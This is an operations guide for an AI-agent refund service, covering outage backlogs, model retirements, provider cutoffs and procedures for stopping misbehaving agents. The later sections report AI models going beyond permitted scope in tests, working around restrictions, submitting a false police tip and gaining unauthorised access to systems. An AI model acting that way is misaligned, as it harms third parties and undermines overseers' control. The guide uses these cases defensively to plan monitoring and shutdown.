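A four-hour outage leaves 4 × 100 = 400 cases waiting, and the agents have only their spare capacity to clear them:

time to clear = cases waiting ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 400 ÷ (150 − 100) = 8 hours

A four-hour outage therefore affects customers for 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is sensitive to small changes because the spare capacity is a small difference between two large numbers.

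| Situation | Cases waiting | Spare capacity per hour | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 400 | 50 | 8 hours |
| A fixed rule settles 30 cases an hour during the outage | 280 | 50 | 5.6 hours |
| The agents run 10% slower afterwards | 400 | 35 | 11.4 hours |
| Arrivals are 20% higher afterwards | 400 | 30 | 13.3 hours |

The provider's rate limit also has to be high enough to clear the backlog. At 150 cases an hour, the agents send almost 23 requests a minute instead of the usual 15, so a limit of 15 would keep the backlog from shrinking.

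The first cases to settle are those with an unknown payment status, perhaps one or two of the ten that were open when the model failed. The payment connection usually still works during a model outage, so ordinary code can check these payments straight away.

Urgent cases come next. If nobody has handled them by hand during the outage, 36 are waiting, and the agents can clear them in about 15 minutes at full speed. New urgent cases should also go to the front while the backlog lasts.

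For ordinary cases, the company can choose whether to prioritize the backlog or new cases. If the agents take the oldest case first, nobody waits more than about four hours, but new customers also face a delay, at first of more than two and a half hours. If new cases go straight through and the backlog gets only the spare capacity, new customers notice no delay, but the last person to claim during the outage waits eight hours. The total waiting time across all customers is 2,400 hours either way, so the order only determines who waits. After a four-hour outage, both orders stay within the 24-hour tolerance, but after a full-day outage only oldest-first does.

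Some of the 400 cases will no longer need an agent. A customer may have withdrawn the claim, sent it twice or recovered the money through a bank. A customer who asked about a claim's status may have since found it on the status page. Ordinary code can merge the duplicates and close the withdrawn claims before the agents start. If this removes 40 cases, the backlog clears in 7.2 hours instead of eight.

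Each type of task should have an expiry time and a rule for what happens then. An expired status question can be deleted, but an expired refund claim should go to a person, since the company still owes the customer an answer. When the agent resumes an interrupted case, it should reread the order and payment records before paying, because the facts behind an approval from before the outage may have changed.

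## Preparing for a model to be retired or withdrawn

A queue helps only if the model comes back. After a withdrawal, the refund service's queue would grow by 2,400 cases a day with nothing to clear it, so the company needs another model. How long the company has to find one depends on why it lost the first.

| Cause | Notice | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | Usually two weeks to six months | One model, while the provider's newer ones remain |
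| The provider ends the contract | Whatever the contract provides | Every model from that provider |
| A government order | Possibly none | The models named in the order |
| The provider's insolvency | None guaranteed | Every model, and perhaps the data stored with them |

### Retirement policies and the notice customers get

Providers usually call a model deprecated when they have announced its retirement but still serve it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models, but previews may get only two weeks. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for every publicly released model. As of May 2026, Google Cloud had no minimum number of days. It announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and it blocks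 new access to the old model a month before that date.

The notice in individual cases varies more than these policies suggest:

| Seller and model | Announced | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
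| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None |

The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was typical. Anthropic notified developers, recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and shut the old model down two months later, about 14 months after its release. Requests to it now return a 404 error. Every retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, while some in the first half of 2025 came with about six months, so it is safest to plan for 60 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which is more useful for planning than the notice. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

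GPT-4o received half of OpenAI's six-month minimum, although it appears to be a generally available model. OpenAI gives no reason on its deprecation page.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of returning an error. Google's release notes give the same date for the announcement and the change. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a further notice on 1 December about deprecations and automatic routing. Automatic routing keeps a product running, but at the refund service it would also mean that a model nobody there had tested was deciding who gets paid. Running 40 test cases every day would add less than 2% to the company's model bill and would probably reveal a large change within a day, but it would miss a small one.

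Companies that resell a model set their own retirement dates. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have separate retirement schedules. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) gave five weeks' notice that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Anthropic kept serving Opus 4.1 for more than five months after Copilot's cutoff, and OpenAI kept serving GPT-5 for almost ten months. A company that uses the same model on another cloud as its backup therefore has two retirement dates to track.

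A company can also lose access to an unused backup model before the provider retires it. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them. A company that had planned to fall back on Gemini 2.5 but had never sent it a request could no longer switch to it. The refund service would avoid this by sending 10% of its cases to its second model.

### When the provider ends the contract

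Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change programs. It offers models from several companies as well as its own. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026.

A change-of-control clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI used it two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI described as the maximum notice under the contract. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Existing models would keep working until the cutoff, but Cursor would immediately stop getting new ones, including OpenAI's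 next model, Astra.

European law would not have helped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

As a partial workaround, developers could enter their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*.

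| Restored by the user's own key | Not restored |
|---|---|
| Supported Chat requests | Tab and autocomplete |
| Supported Agent requests | Auto |
| | Cloud and background agents, and Automations |
| | The command-line tool, API and SDK (software development kit) |

Several features in the second column can run unattended, which makes them the closest thing in Cursor to an agent-only product. The refund service could not use this workaround because people claiming a refund do not have API keys.

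Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of the editor's model traffic. He had an interest in making the loss look small, and a share of traffic does not measure how many customers depended on those models. But Cursor had other suppliers, and within hours of the notice Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported.

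OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the 12 November deadline when the day came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal also adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models' outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms the reversal. Cursor's customers had spent 96 days not knowing whether they would keep the models. Moving away turned out to be unnecessary, but customers who waited were relying on a negotiation they could not influence.

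Windsurf, another AI code editor, had much less time. Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in June 2025 with less than five days' notice, according to the software vendor Beam AI. Beam AI argues that Cursor was safe because no single provider carried most of its traffic, but that the same notice would have threatened the company if OpenAI had carried 60%. That seems right if the remaining models can do the same work. The refund service would be at risk because it runs 90% of its cases on one provider.

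Five days is very little time for a company that has prepared nothing. Suppose the refund service wanted to test a replacement model on 300 past cases and first had to establish the right decision in each. At three cases an hour, this would take 100 hours of work, or 25 hours for each of the four trained people. That would use more than three of the five working days before anyone began correcting prompts.

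Before signing, the company should check how much notice the provider must give, whether it may withhold new models during that period, and what happens if either company is sold. For example, if one of the provider's competitors bought the refund service, the service could lose access to its model.

### Government orders and insolvency

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US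 official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's 60-day minimum could not protect anyone from this order, but all its other models kept running, so a customer could have switched to an older Claude model. The damage was probably also limited because few products could have depended on Fable 5 yet. Its earliest retirement date is 9 June 2027, which suggests that Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, only three days before the order. The same order against a year-old model would have stopped many more products.

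Both models are active again on Anthropic's list, but on 12 June no customer could know whether or when they would return. After an order like this, it makes sense to start moving to another model at once.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI's users. If a future order allowed access for US nationals only, the refund service might have to establish its customers' nationality, which it has never asked for.

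Insolvency is harder to plan for because the deprecation policies do not cover it. A provider that runs out of money might keep serving its models while it looks for a buyer, or it might stop as soon as it cannot pay for its servers. A company that uses those models can switch to a second provider, but it also has to keep its own copies of prompts, test cases and logs, since it may lose access to anything stored with the first.

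### Moving to a new model

With 60 days' notice, the refund service could use a timetable like this one:

| Days after the notice | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | List every part of the product that depends on the old model |
| 6–20 | Adapt the prompts and run the fixed test set |
| 21–25 | Run both models on a day's live cases and review the differences |
| 26–40 | Move 10% of cases to the new model, then 50% |
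| 41–60 | Run everything on the new model and keep the old one as a way back |

To inventory the models they use, Anthropic's customers can export their usage by API key and model. OpenAI can return a shutdown date with each model's record, so a short program could check the dates every day. Neither method finds models that a company uses through somebody else's software. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. At many companies, the people who built those workflows probably aren't engineers and don't read a model provider's emails.

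Many models have a dated name for one fixed version and a shorter alias that points to it. The inventory should record both, because a shutdown list may include only one. In a reply to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that the shutdown list included an alias but not the dated version behind it, and asked whether that version would be shut down too.

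It should also cover whatever the company has adjusted to suit the old model, such as prompts, timeouts and request settings. For example, the refund service might have set temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero for consistency. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature except the default, so every request would fail if the service changed only the model's name from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5. Customers who have trained their own version of an OpenAI model lose it on the same day the underlying model is retired.

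**The test set** is a fixed collection of past cases for which people have already agreed on the right decision. It should include rare but costly kinds, such as fraudulent claims and urgent ones. Its size limits what it can show. If a model makes no mistake of a certain kind in *n* cases, there is a useful rule of thumb for how common that mistake could still be:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence)

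After 300 cases without a wrong payment, the true rate of wrong payments could still be 1%, which would mean one an hour at the refund service. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, more than the service receives in a day.

The company should store the test set itself. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for Evals, its product for running such tests, and for a feature that stored customers' prompts. Anyone who relied on both had to move their testing tools in the same months as their models.

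**Running both models.** Past cases may not resemble this week's, so the next step is to send live cases to both models while only the old one can act. The new model can look up orders, but when it requests a payment, the code records the request without making the payment. This compares the two models' decisions but doesn't show what the new one would do after a payment succeeded or failed. OpenAI advises comparing speed and cost at the same time. If the models disagree on 4% of a day's 2,400 cases, four people have 96 cases to review, which takes each of them eight hours.

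**Staged traffic** limits the harm from mistakes that the tests missed. Suppose the new model decides three cases in 100 wrongly and the old model decides one in 100 wrongly. Sending 10% of cases to the new model would cause about five extra wrong decisions a day, compared with 48 if the company had switched everything at once. Each case should stay with one model from start to finish, so that the company can trace a mistake to the model that made it. Each stage has to last longer than the number of cases alone would require, because customers may take days to notice and report a wrong refusal.

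A **rollback setting** returns new cases to the old model. It works only until the retirement date, so the timetable finishes the move by day 40. Sending the old model a few cases a day in the meantime confirms that it still works. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown, but a company should have that agreement in writing before relying on it. If, as Kim estimates, most migrations happen after the shutdown, many companies switch with no way to return to the old model.

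When a model is withdrawn without notice, a company has to skip most of these steps, and it is far better off if it already has a test set and a working second model. The refund service could send its urgent cases to the second model immediately and queue the rest. At 150 cases an hour, that model would finish the 300 test cases in two hours, or slightly longer if it was also handling the urgent ones. If it gave a wrong or unclear decision in 12 of them, the four trained people could review those in another hour. The company would know within about half a working day whether to move the ordinary cases, which can wait 24 hours. As with any emergency switch, it might have to accept somewhat worse decisions for a while.

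### Downloadable weights as insurance

Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a company that has stored a copy can keep using it after the developer retires the model, goes bankrupt or refuses to deal with the company, as long as the licence permits it.

Storing the file costs little compared with running it. The machine in the earlier example could handle 40 cases an hour, so the service would need four to process 150. Suppose each costs $5 an hour to rent:

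| Arrangement | Cost in a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Four machines all year | $175,200 | Full capacity at once |
| One machine all year | $43,800 | All the urgent cases and 31 others an hour |
| Weights in storage, four machines for one month | $14,400 | Full capacity, if machines are available that day |

The prices are invented, and they would be lower with a server that handles several requests at once. The service pays $10,000 a month for its usual model, so keeping four machines running would more than double its bill. The third arrangement is cheap, but after a government order against a popular model, many other companies would be trying to rent the same hardware.

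As a middle course, the service could rent a published model from a hosting company for its daily 10% share, without running its own machines. Several hosts may offer the same model, so if one dropped it at 14 days' notice, the service could move to another and keep nearly all its prompts and tests.

When a company stores a downloaded model as a fallback, the quality of the model's decisions matters more than the hardware. The strongest models generally can't be downloaded, but deciding whether to give a refund may not require one. The company can test whether a weaker model is good enough for its product by running it on the test set. A stored model also doesn't change after it is downloaded, so its faults remain unless the company corrects them.

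Downloaded weights also carry a legal risk. The order of June 2026 concerned rented models, but a government could forbid companies to use a model they had already downloaded, even though the stored copy would still run.

Customers may exclude models from particular developers or countries, so if the refund service hopes to work for larger companies, it should ask them about such rules before it chooses a reserve model. A model that does slightly worse on the test set may be the safer choice if every customer accepts it.

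## Stopping an agent that misbehaves

Unlike a withdrawn model, a misbehaving agent keeps paying refunds at its usual speed, so it will pass a health check that tests only whether the model responds. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a switch to manual work, for example an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That trigger would miss an agent that pays every claim it should refuse, because its error rate would be zero.

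Alarms for this kind of fault have to measure results. Suppose the refund agents handle 100 claims an hour and normally approve about 60. Chance variation would put hourly approvals between 50 and 70 about 95% of the time, so ten wrongly approved claims would be hard to spot in a single hour. Over four hours the normal range is roughly 220 to 260, and the same fault would raise approvals to about 280. But if the agents wrongly refused as many claims as they wrongly approved, the approval rate wouldn't change. To catch that, the company has to watch complaints and reopened cases, and have somebody read a few decisions every day.

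Switching to another copy doesn't help if the model itself is at fault. The fault may appear in only some runs, so a restart can seem to fix it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. At that rate, an unfixed model would have three clean runs in a row about half the time, and the chance of a clean streak falls below 5% only at 13 runs. The test ran without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so the rate does not apply to a refund agent.

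### The incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

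On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer because it also rules out actions nobody thought to prohibit.

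Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases were found in a review of old transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. Over 81 days, the refund service would settle more than 194,000 refund cases.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removed one permission and left the models running. It was probably less disruptive than it would be for a company whose customers depend on that access. Rijo notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so readers can't tell how common the incidents are.

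### Steps short of a full stop

In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by TinyFish. Containing a fault does not always mean switching everything off. The refund service has five options, from mildest to most severe:

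| Step | What the agents can still do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for each action | Everything, once a person agrees | People may not keep up |
| Remove permissions | Read claims and prepare decisions, but not pay | Customers wait for their money |
| Make the agents read-only | Look things up, but change nothing | No case moves forward |
| Stop new tasks | Finish the ten or so open cases | Those ten may also go wrong |
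| Stop everything | Nothing | One or two payments may have an unknown status |

The company can combine the steps. For example, it can stop new tasks and require approval for any payment in the cases still open.

Requiring approval for every action takes a lot of labour, though it sounds like the safest way to keep working. If checking a payment takes five minutes, the four trained people can approve 48 an hour, while the agents normally approve 60. People who do this all day may also start agreeing with the agent out of habit. It makes more sense to require approval only for some actions, such as payments above $200.

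A company can also adjust an agent's permissions before anything goes badly wrong. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which agents gain permissions by performing reliably over time and lose them when their performance drops. A refund agent might start with a $50 payment limit, move up to $200 after a month of good decisions, and drop back if its mistakes increase.

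If only one kind of case looks wrong, the company may not need to restrict the others. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a quarantine that suspends a single session or transaction queue without crashing the agent. The refund service could hold claims about damaged goods and keep processing those about duplicate charges. NHIMG, a trade publication on the security of software identities, recommends a similar staged response for agents that do essential work, but notes that no universal standard exists yet.

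The product's own code should enforce all these limits. The model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, but the code runs the tools, so it can reject a payment request whatever the model returns. An agent may also work around a limit. If it loses its payment tool but still has the task of compensating a customer, it might issue store credit or order a replacement instead. The company should therefore remove every tool the agent could use to give away money or goods, or remove the task along with the payment tool.

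Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. NHIMG points out that an off switch can't reliably undo actions already queued, approved or delegated to other agents. An agent may also be able to keep using stored login tokens after a shutdown. A full stop at the refund service therefore has to cancel scheduled payments and revoke the agents' access at the payment company. According to a summary on the blog jcmunera, the six agencies' guidance calls for the ability to revoke an agent's identity immediately on every system it can log in to.

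### When a suspicion is strong enough

Suppose that stopping the refund service costs $500 an hour in staff time and lost customers, while a real fault costs $4,000 an hour. The $4,000 includes wrong payments, compensation, and about 33 hours of work to check the 100 cases decided in that hour. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, continuing costs 4,000 × *p* an hour on average. The company should stop when this exceeds the cost of stopping:

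4,000 × p > 500, which means p > 12.5%

A manager who waits to stop an agent until a fault is more likely than not has waited too long. When the chance of a fault is 50%, letting the agent continue costs an average of $2,000 an hour, four times as much as stopping it.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold. If the same fault might also send customers' details to strangers, and the company values that harm at $6,000 an hour, the threshold falls to 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%. False alarms raise it, because a needless stop costs extra: staff have to restart the agents, and they may take the next alarm less seriously. If *I* is the irreversible harm per hour and *F* is the extra cost of an hour's needless stop, then:

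threshold = (500 + F) ÷ (4,000 + I + F)

| Situation | I | F | Stop when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | $0 | $0 | 12.5% |
| Irreversible harm possible | $6,000 | $0 | 5% |
| False alarms cost extra | $0 | $500 | 22% |
| Both | $6,000 | $500 | 9.5% |

Nobody can accurately estimate the harm from disclosing private details, so a fixed rule may work better in such cases, such as stopping all payments and emails after the first confirmed disclosure.

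The rule also requires an estimate of *p*, and an alarm is often weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and the alarm goes off in 90% of faulty hours and 1% of healthy ones. Every 1,000 hours would then bring an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms would be real. The service would have about 88 false alarms a year, and stopping for an hour for each would cost almost $44,000.

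At 8%, the basic rule is to continue, but it considers only two options. Suppose the company could hold payments for $100 an hour while the agents went on preparing decisions, and that this would prevent $3,000 of the $4,000 in harm. The average costs per hour would then be:

| Probability of a real fault | Continue | Hold payments | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $120 | $130 | $500 |
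| 8% | $320 | $180 | $500 |
| 36% | $1,440 | $460 | $500 |
| 60% | $2,400 | $700 | $500 |

Holding payments is the cheapest choice between about 3% and 40%, and stopping everything is worthwhile only above 40%. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how AI developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, likewise recommends a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown. It also warns that too many false alarms teach people to ignore alerts.

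Holding payments gives the company time to check for a fault. The four trained people can check 12 recent decisions in one hour. If a fault is making one decision in ten wrong, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 11% if the agents are making their normal one mistake in 100. If they find a mistake, the probability of a fault would rise from 8% to 36%, and the company would keep payments on hold and investigate further. If they find none, the probability would fall to 3%, and the company would return to normal. Nobody would be settling urgent cases by hand during that hour, but those customers can wait up to four hours.

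Some faults do damage too quickly for people to meet before stopping the agent. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. At that rate, a ten-minute meeting would have allowed more than $70 million in further losses. The refund service normally pays out at most $6,000 an hour, or $9,000 while clearing a backlog, so its code could automatically hold all payments once the total reached $10,000 in an hour.

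For slower faults, somebody on duty needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause production. Amazon similarly lets its customer support staff withdraw a defective product from sale. At the refund service, any of the four trained people could be allowed to hold payments, since a needless hold costs only about $100 an hour. A full stop costs more, so it might require a manager, or a named deputy on nights and weekends.

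### Logs, affected cases and repairs

The company should save the evidence before anyone restarts the agents or edits their prompts, because a restart may erase the state that caused the fault. The evidence includes the model's exact version, the prompts, the tool requests and their results, and any recent changes to settings or data. The company should also keep the logs where the agents cannot write, which jcmunera lists among the six agencies' recommendations.

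The next job is to find which cases went wrong, and the first search can easily be too narrow. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this scan missed some relevant transcripts, including a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two passes. The first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and in the second, Claude reviewed those in more detail. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

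The refund service could use the same two-pass method in the earlier example, where one decision in ten was wrong for two days. Ordinary code could search the 4,800 cases for refunds larger than the order and refunds refused despite a recorded duplicate charge. The second model could also decide every case again with payments disabled, which would take 32 hours at 150 cases an hour. If these checks flagged 480 cases, the four people would each need 40 hours to review them, instead of 400 hours for the whole set.

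They would also need to sample the 4,320 cases that nobody flagged. If a sample of 300 contained no mistakes, the error rate across all 4,320 could still be as high as 1%, or about 43 cases. The search should start from the last time the company knows the agents were working properly, which may be well before the first complaint.

The company should start with urgent customers whose claims were wrongly refused. They may have given up, so it has to contact them rather than wait for them to complain. Customers who received too much are even less likely to get in touch, but their cases are less pressing. Asking for $60 back could take more staff time and lose more goodwill than the money is worth, so the company might write off small overpayments and pursue only large ones. It can reverse payments the same way as after an interrupted task. If a mistake affected somebody outside the company,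 as the false tip did, the company should tell them as soon as it has confirmed the basic facts.

Operators can restore the agents' access in roughly the reverse order of the five steps, first letting them read data, then letting them make payments with approval for each one, and finally letting them handle a small share of cases on their own. If the fault spoiled one decision in ten, an agent that still had it at that rate would have less than a 5% chance of making 29 correct decisions in a row, so a run that long is evidence that the fault is gone or less frequent.

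### When the provider restricts or withdraws the model

A provider may also discover that its model is dangerous and restrict it for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures, which they call deployment corrections, into five classes. The last column applies them to the refund service:

| Class | Examples | Possible effect on the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking certain users, or serving only an approved list | No model, unless the company is on the list |
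| Access frequency limits | A cap on prompts or tool calls | At half the usual 900 requests an hour, only 50 cases an hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters, shorter context windows, less autonomy | Long cases fail, and filters block some harmless ones |
| Use case restrictions | A ban on high-stakes uses, or limits on tools | Agents may be unable to look up orders or pay |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, or deleting it | No model |

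A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, users find a way to misuse a model, so the developer limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

The paper adapts a four-stage process from NIST's guidance on computer security incidents:

1. **Preparation.** The developer identifies possible threats, sets the triggers for each response, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers.
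2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on how people use the model and how it behaves, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass serious ones to the people who can act.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts the relevant authorities, limits the immediate harm, works on the cause, and helps customers move to their fallbacks.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repaired model before releasing it again, informs customers, and investigates why earlier checks missed the problem.

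O'Brien and colleagues want the fallbacks written into contracts or terms of use before anything goes wrong. Depending on the customer, the fallback could be continued access through an approved list, an older model, software without AI, or human operators. Without a fallback, a shutdown could break customers' products, and a developer who fears this may be less willing to act. They also suggest exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer is not under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

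The advice is mainly about catastrophic risks and customers whose work is critical to safety. The developer would contact those customers first, and the refund service would probably not be among them. Its operators could learn of a shutdown from error messages, and a contract with such an exception might not even give them a credit.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared standard security practice with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found significant room for improvement in monitoring and incident response after a model's release.

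Anthropic has since used measures from several of the five classes:

- **Capability restrictions.** In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, these should lead Claude to refuse only a very narrow set of topics. A refund agent would rarely notice them.
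- **Tool limits.** The suspension of live internet access in October 2026 belongs here, although it applied to internal evaluations and not to customers.
- **Shutdown.** The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed a government order, not a fault that Anthropic's own monitoring had found.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor for tests that closely resembles the paper's execution stage. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Similarly, if a payment doesn't match any order, the refund service's code could reject it, suspend that case and notify one of the trained people while the other cases continue.

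None of these measures gives customers a replacement for the model they lose. Before signing a contract, the refund service should ask which restrictions the provider can impose without notice, whom it will contact, and whether an older model would remain available. It should also assume that some emergencies will affect the older model. In another scenario from the paper, a developer shuts down a model that has been secretly taking computing power from other users' requests, and refuses to restore any earlier version until it knows whether those versions can do the same.

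## Handing the work to people

When the refund service has no model that is both available and trustworthy, the four trained people have to settle the urgent cases. The company has to prepare for this because people and agents need different things to do the same job. For example, an agent looks up an order through a software tool, while a person needs a screen.

### What people need before they can take over

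The company needs to know who is on call at any hour and who will step in if that person is ill. Each person also needs the authority to decide a claim and pay it. In an agent-only product, that authority may exist only in the agents' settings, and the agents may have the only login at the payment provider. If people borrow that login, they lose access as soon as the company revokes it after a fault. Each person should therefore have a separate login and a written payment limit, and somebody should be available to approve larger amounts.

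A company that started with agents may never have built an interface for people. A basic page could show the complaint, the order, the fraud check and any earlier payments, with buttons to pay, refuse or ask the customer a question. It has to read these directly from the databases, since a search page that relies on an agent will be down too. Each payment made through the page should carry the same idempotency key that an agent would use for that claim. Otherwise a person could repeat a payment that an agent made just before the outage.

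About ten cases are open when the model fails, and the model can't explain what it was doing with them. The product's code therefore has to save a short summary of each case after every step, such as "Duplicate charge of $60 on order 7310. Fraud check passed. Payment requested at 14:02, no confirmation yet." A log of nine model responses contains the same facts, but a person might need several minutes to find them. Ordinary code should fill in the payment status from the database, because the agent's version may be wrong, especially if the handover followed a suspected fault.

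People also need a runbook, the written steps for the emergency. AWS recommends ranking the processes that depend on agents by how much harm an outage would do, and writing runbooks for the most important ones first. The table shows what AWS wants each runbook to contain, with an example for the refund service's urgent cases:

| Part of the runbook | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No usable model for one hour |
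| Steps | Open the oldest urgent case, read the summary, check the order and payment records, decide, pay or refuse, and write to the customer |
| Access | Personal logins for the case page and the payment company |
| Contacts | The manager on duty, a named deputy, and the payment company's emergency number |
| Expected time | One hour to start, then 20 minutes a case |
| Return to the agents | Ten successful probes in a row, and no payment with an unknown status |

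One of AWS's example triggers is a complete failure of the agent system for five minutes. Five minutes would be too short for the refund service, because people would be called in for many outages that end by themselves. But AWS's reason for setting a trigger in advance still applies: without one, operators lose time debating whether the situation is bad enough. AWS also suggests that the alert name the condition that was met.

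According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is to keep the runbook in a system that depends on the agents. If a company's staff ask an internal AI assistant for every procedure, nobody may be able to find the instructions during an outage. AWS recommends keeping the runbook in a separate, reliable location and giving everyone on call an offline copy. It also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. If only one of the refund service's four people can approve payments above $200, nobody can approve the larger urgent claims while that person is on holiday.

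The rules for deciding a claim may be the hardest part of the runbook to write. In an agent-only company, they may exist only in the agents' prompts, and some of what the agents do may not be written down anywhere. The runbook has to set out which claims the company pays, which it refuses and which need more evidence, preferably with examples from past cases.

### How many people it takes

If each person handles three cases an hour, keeping up with all 100 takes 34 people working at once. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so covering each position around the clock takes 4.2 employees. Covering all 34 takes about 143, before allowing for holidays and illness.

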